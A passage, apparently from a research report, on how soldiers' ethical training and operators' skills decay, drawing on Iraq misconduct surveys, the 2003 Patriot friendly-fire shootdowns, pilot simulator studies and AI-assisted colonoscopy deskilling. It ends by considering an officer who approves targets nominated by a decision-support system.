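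In the Army's 2007 data, misconduct rose for the first nine or ten months of a deployment and then declined, and the decline did not depend on how much combat soldiers had seen. The brigade's second survey took place at about the eleventh month, when such a decline would have begun. But for that decline to explain the whole result, misconduct would have had to drop below its fourth-month level within a few weeks, which seems unlikely. Warner's team also cites an analysis of the 2007 survey in which longer service in Iraq was associated with more misconduct and less willingness to report it.

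Self-reporting is a more serious weakness. During the course, leaders went through the results of the Army's earlier surveys and explained what they expected of their soldiers. Months later, the soldiers answered many of the same questions. They were anonymous and so safe from punishment, but they may still have given the answers they knew their leaders wanted. Some may also have agreed out of habit. More than half agreed with every one of nine statements about the course, including the complaint that it gave the impression that all soldiers commit ethical violations.

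Habitual agreement cannot explain all of the improvement, because soldiers also became less likely to agree that torture was acceptable. The word "unnecessarily" may have hidden part of the improvement, because a soldier who learned from the course that kicking in a door had been needless would be more likely to count it as misconduct. On balance, the course probably did some good, particularly by making soldiers surer of what their leaders expected, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

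The study is of little use for deciding when soldiers need a refresher, because the researchers surveyed the brigade only once after the course. If the course caused the improvement, some of it lasted three months. The improvement may have been fading by then, or still growing as soldiers and their leaders kept talking about the course. Nobody reported surveying the brigade again after it went home.

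### Combat, stress and forgetting

The researchers also examined which soldiers in the second sample admitted damaging property or hitting a non-combatant without need. They scored combat exposure from 0 to 45. Each extra point raised the odds of such mistreatment by about 7 per cent, after adjustment for age, rank, education, mental health and other differences. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside their base averaged 19 points, and the rest averaged 8. A difference of ten points, slightly less than the gap between these groups, would nearly double the odds (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97).

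Post-traumatic stress disorder, which some commentators had blamed for atrocities, had no separate effect on mistreatment. Soldiers who screened positive for it had more than four times the odds of mistreatment that other soldiers had, but the difference vanished after the researchers adjusted for combat and the other factors. Depression is harder to rule out because its estimated effect remained large and narrowly missed the usual threshold of statistical significance. Only 28 soldiers had admitted mistreatment, too few to determine whether depression had an effect.

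Nearly all these soldiers had taken the same course at about the same time, so time since training cannot explain why some mistreated civilians and others did not. For the same reason, the analysis could not test whether soldiers would behave worse two years after training than two months after it.

The Army's 2007 survey gives a better, though indirect, test of whether soldiers misbehaved because they were forgetting their pre-deployment training. It covered soldiers at every stage of a deployment, from the first month to the fifteenth. Those who had been in Iraq longer admitted more misconduct, but the U.S. Army Medical Command could explain this increase by the additional combat they had seen. Misconduct then declined in the last months, when any pre-deployment training was oldest. If forgetting had been the cause, misconduct should have kept rising with time, even among soldiers with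 equal combat exposure.

This is evidence that forgetting was not the main cause, but it does not rule forgetting out. The survey questioned different soldiers at each stage, and some had probably received more training in Iraq or learned from experience there. Before the new course, 30 per cent of the brigade's sample had faced a situation in which they did not know what to do, so training had room to help. Stress can also keep people from using a rule they remember. Thompson and Jetly review experiments in which people under stress had narrower attention and poorer short-term memory, and were less able to reason deliberately.

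For example, Larsen (2001), in *Decision Making by Military Students Under Severe Stress*, tested 44 Norwegian military cadets who had gone almost five days without sleep. Instructors ordered them to attack a camp, saying it was full of lifelike dummies. The figures were living people, who began to move before the order to fire. The instructors had secretly disabled the weapons. Twenty-six cadets pulled the trigger, including 11 who had noticed something odd. Of the 18 who held their fire, 16 had realised that the people were alive, but only one tried to warn the others. All the cadets knew without a refresher course that they should not shoot living people in an exercise.

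### What the Red Cross learned about restraint

The Red Cross has twice studied why fighters who know the law do or do not follow it. *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004), by Daniel Muñoz-Rojas and Jean-Jacques Frésard, drew on surveys of combatants in countries that had been through war. Combatants often accepted the rules in general but argued that a particular enemy was an exception, for instance because the other side had broken the rules first. Obedience and loyalty to the group made such reasoning easier. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard put little faith in a fighter's private conscience and recommended clear orders, training that turns rules into routine, and punishment for those who disobey.

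*The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018) kept the rules and orders but gave more weight to what soldiers believe. It found that teaching the law alone influences conduct less than linking the law to soldiers' own values and their idea of a professional soldier. Small-unit habits mattered a great deal, as did junior sergeants, who show new soldiers every day which rules the unit takes seriously. Lynch's course, in which immediate superiors led the discussions, was already consistent with much of this advice.

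The two studies disagree mainly about whether soldiers must accept a rule as their own or only obey it. Orders are easier to teach and enforce, and a tired soldier can follow one without much thought. But an order works only for situations that someone foresaw, and the operator at the airbase has none for a cargo plane with a broken transponder. If she cares only about complying, she may let the battery fire because the label permits it, whereas believing that protecting civilians is part of her job would give her a reason to look again.

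*Combatant Socialization and Norms of Restraint* (Bell 2022) offers some evidence that military life can change such beliefs. Bell surveyed cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and others who trained part-time at civilian universities. First-year cadets in both groups gave similar answers. The West Point cadets weakly agreed at first that killing a civilian is justifiable if it saves a soldier's life, but disagreed by their final year. The part-time cadets' views did not change. Bell attributes the shift to the academy's intense shared life rather than its extra law classes. However, the survey recorded the opinions of students who had not had to make this choice in battle.

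Soldiers can be loyal to their comrades and still uphold the law. Canadian researchers collected 2,512 survey responses from troops who served in Afghanistan between 2008 and 2010. Depending on the task force, 73 to 92 per cent said they would or might report comrades to stop them from mistreating non-combatants, and 85 to 97 per cent would or might step in themselves. Because these figures include soldiers who only "might" act, they cannot be fairly compared with the American ones. Still, the higher figures for stepping in suggest that many soldiers who dislike informing on a friend would still stop him. Training could draw on that loyalty by presenting intervention as a way to protect a comrade from a terrible mistake.

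### Ethical dilemmas in field exercises

Thompson and Jetly, who worked for Canada's defence research agency and its military health service, propose that armies include moral decisions in their hardest field exercises. Soldiers would face these decisions while tired, rushed and busy with another mission, then discuss them afterwards with leaders who had served in similar operations. Some cases should have no good answer, so that soldiers learn to choose between bad ones. Thompson and Jetly would keep classroom teaching, which gives people time to reason, but they doubt that soldiers who practise moral reasoning only at a desk will be able to do it in a firefight.

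Canada tried this in Exercise Maple Guardian, a three-week rehearsal for troops about to leave for Afghanistan. During a patrol or a reconstruction task, soldiers might come across a woman being beaten, or hear that Afghan police were stealing or committing sexual abuse. Controllers checked whether the soldiers responded and whether their reports reached each level of command. If the response was poor, the controllers could repeat the event, add another or stop the exercise to talk to the leaders.

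The argument for such exercises is good, but there is little evidence to support it. Thompson and Jetly report no scores from Maple Guardian and no comparison with troops who trained without the dilemmas. They acknowledge that training schedules are already too full and that some soldiers may at first become more vulnerable to distress as they grow more aware of moral problems.

Combining hard training with ethical discussion does not automatically improve conduct either. The US Marine Corps runs a programme that combines martial arts with short talks on ethical cases. Siedlik and colleagues surveyed 55 new marines over six weeks of training and found that they became more willing to act unethically and to excuse others who did. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the programme or the rest of military training was responsible.

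Unlike the Iraq study, a Swiss classroom study included a second test after the training had ended. Seiler, Fischer and Voegtli (2011), in *Developing Moral Decision-Making Competence*, gave 46 officers a five-day course built on real dilemmas from Swiss missions. The officers worked out each case alone, then in small groups. Independent raters scored their written solutions and found a clear improvement by the last day. Six months later, 20 of the officers took another test and scored lower than at the end of the course but higher than at the start.

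This study comes closer than most research on skill retention to measuring how moral judgement decays. It suggests that moral judgement fades within months but does not disappear. The later test included only 20 officers, too few to give a reliable rate of decay, and the officers wrote essays without anything like a twelve-second limit.

### From a patrol to a console

None of these researchers studied people who supervise weapons from a screen, so applying their findings to the operator at the airbase is an inference. Most of the misconduct in the Iraq surveys happened face to face, and much of it probably came from anger or contempt, whereas her most likely failure is to accept a wrong label. The most relevant survey questions were about following the rules of engagement, and Warner's team found no clear improvement there. Even those questions measured soldiers' impressions of their units,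 not the accuracy of anyone's decisions.

The operator's stress is different too. The combat scale counted ambushes, sniper fire and dead bodies, so someone who works far from the fighting could score close to zero after a year of exhausting shifts. A drone operator may watch a family for days and then see a strike hit their street. The operator at the airbase has reason to fear for her own safety, because the possible missile may be heading toward her. A commander should not take a low combat score as proof that an operator will stay calm.

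An operator working at a distance, who has never met the people under the flight path, is less likely to hate them but may also find it easier to treat them as marks on a display. The Iraq data cannot show which effect is stronger.

Chain teaching relied on small groups who lived and fought together and on leaders who had faced the same problems as their soldiers. A console crew may change with every shift, and its supervisor may never have seen a doubtful track outside a simulator. The supervisor could still tell the crew what he expects, but he would need recorded cases to make up for the missing shared experience.

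Speaking up probably carries over best. The one Norwegian cadet who tried to warn the others did what an operator must do when the data on her screen contradict a label everyone else has accepted. A crew could practise this with a recorded track that the supervisor confidently calls hostile, although its flight data suggest an airliner. The instructor would score whether anyone objected in time and whether the supervisor listened. The commander could also tell operators beforehand that he will defend a reasonable override even if the track turns out to have been a missile. Without that promise, an operator may see the error and know the law but still not override.

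## The Patriot missile crews of 2003

Soldiers can object to a computer's wrong identification of a target only if they notice the error. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after their computers had warned of incoming missiles, killing all three people aboard. The published investigations suggest that the crews had never learned to question such warnings, and contain little evidence that the skill had been learned and then lost.

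### The automatic mode

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air, its computer classifies them, and a small crew in a van supervises the launchers. An operator must authorise firing in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), published by the Center for a New American Security, he traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a short-lived system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where a computer is much more likely to misclassify a track. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode.

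In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to take part in every step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no accidents, and the Army left the war with great confidence in the automatic mode.

Patriot performed well against missiles in 2003 too. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight clear successes and one probable one. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and when aircraft outnumber missiles by that much, even very accurate software can produce a worrying share of false alarms. If it mistook one sortie in every 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms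 alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. Of the 11 actual engagements by American units, two, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF board of inquiry. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol appear on its display. The symbol indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was heading straight for the crew.

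The computer classified missiles partly by flight profile. A descending Tornado met its criteria, which were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq. Another criterion was the lack of a reply to an identification query. The battery sent an encrypted query, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used.

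The crew had about a minute to decide. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture and could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew fired, as its rules of engagement for self-defence allowed. The missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

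Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. The British figure seems more reliable for the whole episode, since the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, though Hawley may have been counting only the last stage of the decision. A crew with a minute can radio its neighbours or watch whether the track changes course, but a crew with ten seconds can do little more than follow its drill.

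The board listed eight contributory factors, including airspace planning and the transponder. One factor covered both crew training and firing doctrine. Defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the engagement computers in automatic mode. A computer could still select a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

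On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

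There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit. In Hawley's reconstruction, the interceptor's seeker found an F/A-18 that happened to be nearby. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, and The Register (2004) reports that he died instantly.

The Defense Science Board and Hawley's own 2007 report give a simpler version, in which the system classified the jet itself as a ballistic missile. If the later account is right, skill at recognising aircraft on a radar display would not have helped, because the track that alarmed everyone did not come from an aircraft. Someone would have had to suspect interference or know what the order would set off.

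An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and a clear case of hindsight bias. He argued that the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Drilled to trust

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how the branch had got into this position. He was worried by what he called operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team read the investigators' documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

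Their explanation starts decades before the war. Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without working out what the rest would be or whether a person could do it. Later tests showed that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. After 1991, the branch's culture was to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The branch also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts in the batteries' vans and at battalion headquarters.

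Training reinforced all this. The Army board criticised it for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Drills suit a task with fixed steps, such as setting up a launcher, but in an air battle the crew has to decide what to do next from what it sees. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, point out that a trainee could pass every individual task and still be "clueless" about the battle as a whole. Such a trainee lacks a mental model, an understanding of how the system works that lets its user predict what an action will do. To someone without one, the tactical director's order would look like a sensible step in preparing to fire. He could see the problem with it only by predicting how launchers on standby and a computer in automatic mode would interact.

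Hawley had himself warned the Army about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The laboratory did not publish a version until 2005, so outsiders cannot easily check how specific the original warning was. But others support his diagnosis. The Defense Science Board also found that operators "were trained to trust the system's software", and the British board reached a similar view of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

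Ding (2024) studied four cases in which software contributed to military accident risks. Ding does not deny that people made mistakes in the Patriot accidents, but argues that decisions by procurement officials and contractors about how to develop the software were central. Hawley's chain of causes also begins with design, but the two accounts differ on the remedy. If Ding is right, better training would mainly help crews catch faults that closer work between soldiers and programmers could have removed.

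### Too little training, or too long ago

A skill can decay only if the person once had it. The British board described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as "fully trained" but found that its training had covered generic threats, not threats specific to Iraq or how to identify false alarms. A refresher on the same syllabus, even the week before, would have given the crew more practice in firing in response to a threat symbol on the screen.

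American crews also qualified quickly. Hawley and colleagues estimated from conversations with experts that an officer new to Patriot could qualify to run a battery's engagements in about eight months, while an enlisted operator needed about nine. The enlisted course lasted 19 weeks, but maintenance took up more than half of it, leaving less than ten weeks for learning to fight an air battle. Israeli Patriot officers needed at least 31 months of training and service in a unit. American air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports needed 28 to 40 months, most of it as apprentices. The researchers did not claim that either comparison showed how long Patriot training should be, and they did not compare how well American and Israeli crews performed.

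The clearest evidence against forgetting as the main cause came after the war. From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, a unit trained for a test of new Patriot software, which the Army had developed to fix many of the faults exposed in Iraq. The unit completed its training events without meeting the performance goals. During the test, simulated friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent. These operators had just finished months of training, so a long gap since training cannot explain their errors. The new software may have made the job harder, however, as the Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more to use it than the current training standard provided.

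None of this rules out training decay in 2003. The published accounts do not say when the crews last practised or how they scored, and the full Army and Defense Science Board reports are classified. Hawley allows that the tactical director may once have known what his order would do, but forgetting something under pressure is different from losing it over months without practice. The standby procedure was at most eleven days old, which gave him very little time to learn how it worked with the automatic mode.

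The accidents are closely relevant to one part of the legal judgement the operator at the airbase must make, the duty to verify what a track is. The cargo plane she must identify, whose transponder has failed, is in much the same position as the Tornado was. The dead in 2003 were allied aircrew, and shooting down one's own side by mistake is not in itself a violation of the law of war. But the cruiser USS Vincennes had shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after a similar misidentification, killing civilians. The Patriot cases show almost nothing about proportionality, which was not at issue in either.

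### What changed, and what did not

Hawley thinks the Army's most important response was to accept that the system is not always right. The Army also added oversight to the decisions that lead to a launch. Instructors introduced cases like those of 2003 and taught trainees to query the computer about why it had classified a track as it did. The 2006 test also tried out a larger command team at battalion level, because the branch had recognised that two people in a van could no longer handle engagements alone. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop course that researchers later built to give less experienced crews practice with complex decisions.

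In 2007 Hawley expected further improvements, including unit training built on deliberate practice, which means repeated work on hard cases with an expert correcting each attempt. Ten years later he reported that most of the changes had been additions to the old courses, which the Army had not made much longer. The Army had not adopted the new approaches that researchers had recommended, so most of the deeper training never began. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script and crews met unfamiliar situations.

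Part of the reason was administrative. When a test reveals a fault in Army equipment, the programme manager must produce a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator monitors progress. The evaluator of the 2006 test could not demand a similar plan for faults in training, because other commands were responsible for training. Hawley's team was also under enormous pressure to support the software's release on the promise that someone would fix the problems later. The request for release largely ignored the shortcomings in training.

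Turnover among commanders and operators added to the problem. Vane had left Fort Bliss by late summer 2005, and although his successor extended the research project, neither general controlled how the Army assigned its soldiers. After the 1991 war, the Army had reduced Patriot crews' experience and training. In 2017, Hawley wrote that routine personnel practices still took operators away from the console before they became truly proficient.

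A simple model shows how much this can cost. Suppose each operator needs *L* months at the console to become expert and leaves after *T* months, with arrivals spread evenly. The share of experts in the unit at any time is

(*T* − *L*) ÷ *T*

Hawley's team cites an estimate of about two years of full-time practice for a complex job, so *L* is 24 months. If operators stay for three years, a third of the unit is expert. If they stay for 30 months, the share falls to a fifth, and at two years it is zero. The unit loses expertise when operators leave, even if no one forgets anything, and a yearly refresher cannot replace the practice that newcomers lack.

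### The case for deeper training

Hawley and colleagues wanted the Army to treat operators as managers of a lethal system. Operators would learn how reliable the computer is, why it fails and in which conditions, so that they would know when to trust it and when to check it. For example, an operator might accept a missile label on a track falling steeply from great height but question one on a track descending towards a friendly runway.

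The Tornado case best supports this approach. The aircraft was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to its base. A crew that knew those procedures, and knew how broad the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were, would have had good reason to use more of the minute it had to decide. Waiting is also dangerous, because a real missile could have killed the crew, so operators need to practise judging how long they can safely wait.

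Some organisations prepare people for comparable work. After the Vincennes disaster, more than ten years of US Navy research led to the conclusion that crews of its Aegis air-defence ships needed to practise adapting to ambiguous situations and to train together as teams. In Israel, qualified Patriot operators sat periodic hands-on examinations, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically. Such examinations would reveal both shallow initial training and later decay. The Defense Science Board wanted American exercises to include confusing scenarios with surprises for the crews.

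It is hard to keep surprising trainees, though. Instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has discovered, and once an unusual case enters the syllabus, trainees learn it as another routine. A crew might become excellent at recognising the accidents of 2003 and still fail to recognise a new one. Instructors may also lack a sound method for teaching crews to supervise automated systems. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, whose team included the Army's research institute, write that this skill remains largely unaddressed in air and missile defence.

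### The case for restricting automatic modes

By 2017 Hawley had become less hopeful about training. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon, and he thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect such a person to be reliable. Vane had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are poor at staying alert when nothing happens, and they become less inclined to check a machine that has worked well for a long time. Experiments on automation bias have also examined this tendency. Operators may lose hands-on skill as well, as pilots who rely on automated controls can.

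A restriction on the weapon can take effect at once, and it works even if the operator is not alert or every experienced crew member has been posted elsewhere. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and they shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war. But they did not fire at anything else either, and no more ballistic missiles came. If one had, the crew might not have obtained permission in time. Hawley writes that the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that similar limits were still in force in 2017.

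He would keep the automatic mode because a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm people who insisted on approving each shot. The mode is far harder to justify when missiles are rare and many friendly aircraft are flying, as in 2003. The Defense Science Board likewise called for more operator control, and for new software, displays and training to support it.

The 2 April accident supports this remedy more strongly than the Tornado accident does. If the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode on 2 April, bringing the launchers to ready would not have fired a missile, and an operator would have had one more chance to question the track. The standby procedure added a human step but left the automatic mode on, so an order to ready the launchers resulted in a launch. In the British account of the Tornado accident, the crew itself launched the missile. Requiring a person's approval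 would have changed little there, because the people involved believed the computer. As Hawley puts it, an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. The same can be true in semi-automatic mode if the crew approves whatever the computer recommends.

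## Pilots and doctors who rely on automation

Airline pilots and senior doctors usually learn to work unaided before a machine takes over part of the job. They are therefore a better test of whether relying on a machine makes people lose skills than the Patriot crews of 2003, who had probably never learned to question their computers. In one simulator study, pilots could still fly by hand but often lost track of where they were. After experienced doctors in Poland began using AI, they found fewer growths when working without it than they had before, although a later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss.

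### How automation erodes a skill

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gave the first clear account of the problem, mainly in industrial plants that run continuously under computer control. Engineers automate the cases they can specify in advance, which are mostly routine, so the human operator handles fewer cases and gets less practice. When the machine fails or something unusual happens, the operator has to take over a process that is probably already in trouble, which requires more skill than running it normally.

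An experienced plant operator can change a setting with a few actions and bring the output smoothly to its new level, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may do the same, and may not know whether a fault or his own clumsiness is causing the swings.

An operator who has to take over within seconds also needs to know what has been happening, but has no time to find out. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

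She also worried about later generations. The first people to supervise automated plants relied on what they had learned from running them by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. A recruit who has only ever approved a machine's answers has no skill to lose, but may be as helpless when the machine fails as an operator whose skills have decayed.

Deskilling is easy to miss because results stay good as long as the machine works. Suppose software misclassifies one radar track in 1,000 and the operator catches 80 per cent of its errors, so that two errors in 10,000 tracks get through. If she later catches only 40 per cent, six get through, although the software is no worse. In general, if the software errs at rate *p* and the operator catches a share *c* of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors is

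*p* × (1 − *c*)

An operator working alone might misclassify one track in 100, so even after losing skill she would be much safer with the software than without it. Deskilling is therefore rarely a reason to discard good software. But if a military service assumed she still caught 80 per cent of errors, three times as many mistakes would get through as it expected.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by a few earlier studies. She did not measure how much skill anyone had lost.

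### Airline pilots without their computers

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from American airlines in a NASA simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, including 623 in the past year. They flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (breaking off a landing and climbing away) in sessions totaling about five hours. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation, and a second pilot carried out orders but gave no advice.

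To test hand-flying, the researchers had pilots follow a programmed route with the autopilot on, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows how to steer), and then by hand using only the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 said they practised flying without any of these aids. Even so, on arrival they went off course just once in 48 course assignments and missed 15 per cent of their speed assignments by more than ten knots. They had more trouble with partial automation during missed approaches, when they missed 38 per cent of their speed assignments with the flight director on, against 6 per cent without it.

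The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg of the route. They had to use radio beacons, read a chart and work out what came next. They had all learned to do this in training, but none still practised it. All but one could tune the beacon correctly, but seven misjudged the point at which to break off the approach, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

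The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then introduced three faults. With one exception, the pilots always noticed that something was wrong. But when the altimeter lagged, five pilots did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When a blockage made every airspeed reading false, 15 of the 16 pilots set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots did so at least four times. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died.

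Seven of the pilots in the simulator said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training, but they handled the faults no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5 per cent when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner's team thinks pilots may keep their navigation skills if they follow what the computer is doing, and lose them if they stop paying attention to it. That is plausible, but with only 16 pilots the true correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.8. Distraction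 during the test could also have caused the errors without any earlier loss of skill.

Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the study cannot show how much skill they had lost. But they had learned both hand-flying and navigation thoroughly and now practised neither much, and only their hand-flying held up. The research on forgetting found a similar pattern in pilots who stop flying altogether. For the operator at the airbase, pressing the override is more like hand-flying, while working out what a track is from its speed, height and route is more like navigation.

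Hand-flying also depends on practice. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) tested 57 Airbus pilots on a 45-minute approach and landing and found that their level of practice and training made a significant difference.

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. That November it issued a rule requiring airlines to train pilots in skills such as recovering from a stall and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply. In 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA still could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand. In 2022 the FAA published broader, nonbinding guidance for airlines on maintaining both manual flying and monitoring skills.

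The 2013 rule covers one of the failures that Casner's pilots struggled with, but much of it is about handling the aircraft, which they did best. American airline pilots also must make three take-offs and landings every 90 days to stay current. A pilot can meet that requirement without navigating unaided.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the software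 was on.

The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower.

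The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths, but advanced ones were too rare to be sure.

Workload may also explain part of the fall. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests that doctors may have been tired or short of time. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether doctors were hurrying. They attribute the increase in examinations mainly to Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The mix of patients may therefore have changed in ways the adjustment did not capture.

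They also acknowledge that chance could partly explain the largest falls, at the two centres with the highest initial rates, because unusually good results tend to return towards the average. This tendency does not easily explain the declines at the other two centres.

Three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support. If the Polish doctors had stopped searching as carefully, they might recover faster than if they had forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

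### Norway and other later evidence

A Norwegian trial tested whether doctors did worse after losing access to AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). From November 2021 to June 2025, it followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

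| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the improvement among less experienced doctors while using AI was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the results after using AI are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of detection to a 12 per cent rise. This is evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but a smaller loss remains possible.

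Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have paid little attention to the software, since their results did not improve with it, and so never came to depend on it. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps smaller than five millimetres, which doctors may have started to miss.

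Pedersen's team also describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after the software arrived. But doctors can improve over three years for other reasons, which may have hidden a loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group says it found no evidence of deskilling but agrees that the result calls for caution.

Evidence from other kinds of professional judgement is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) calls the colonoscopy findings inconsistent. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) combined five trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI increased detection while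 these doctors were using it. Its priority for future research is how training with AI affects doctors' later work without it.

### Approving a machine's choices every day

Suppose an officer at a headquarters reviews targets nominated by a decision-support system and approves thirty a day. On paper she is current and very experienced. Every case gives her practice in identification if she studies the images and reports and decides what the object is before she looks at the nomination. If she reads the nomination first and then looks for a reason to object, she mostly practises agreeing with the system.

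An operator of military AI may stop making legal judgements herself. If each nominated target comes with an estimate of civilian harm, she can approve an attack by checking that the estimate is below her commander's limit, without judging whether the attack is proportionate. After a year of this, she might struggle to make that judgement when the estimate is missing or plainly wrong.

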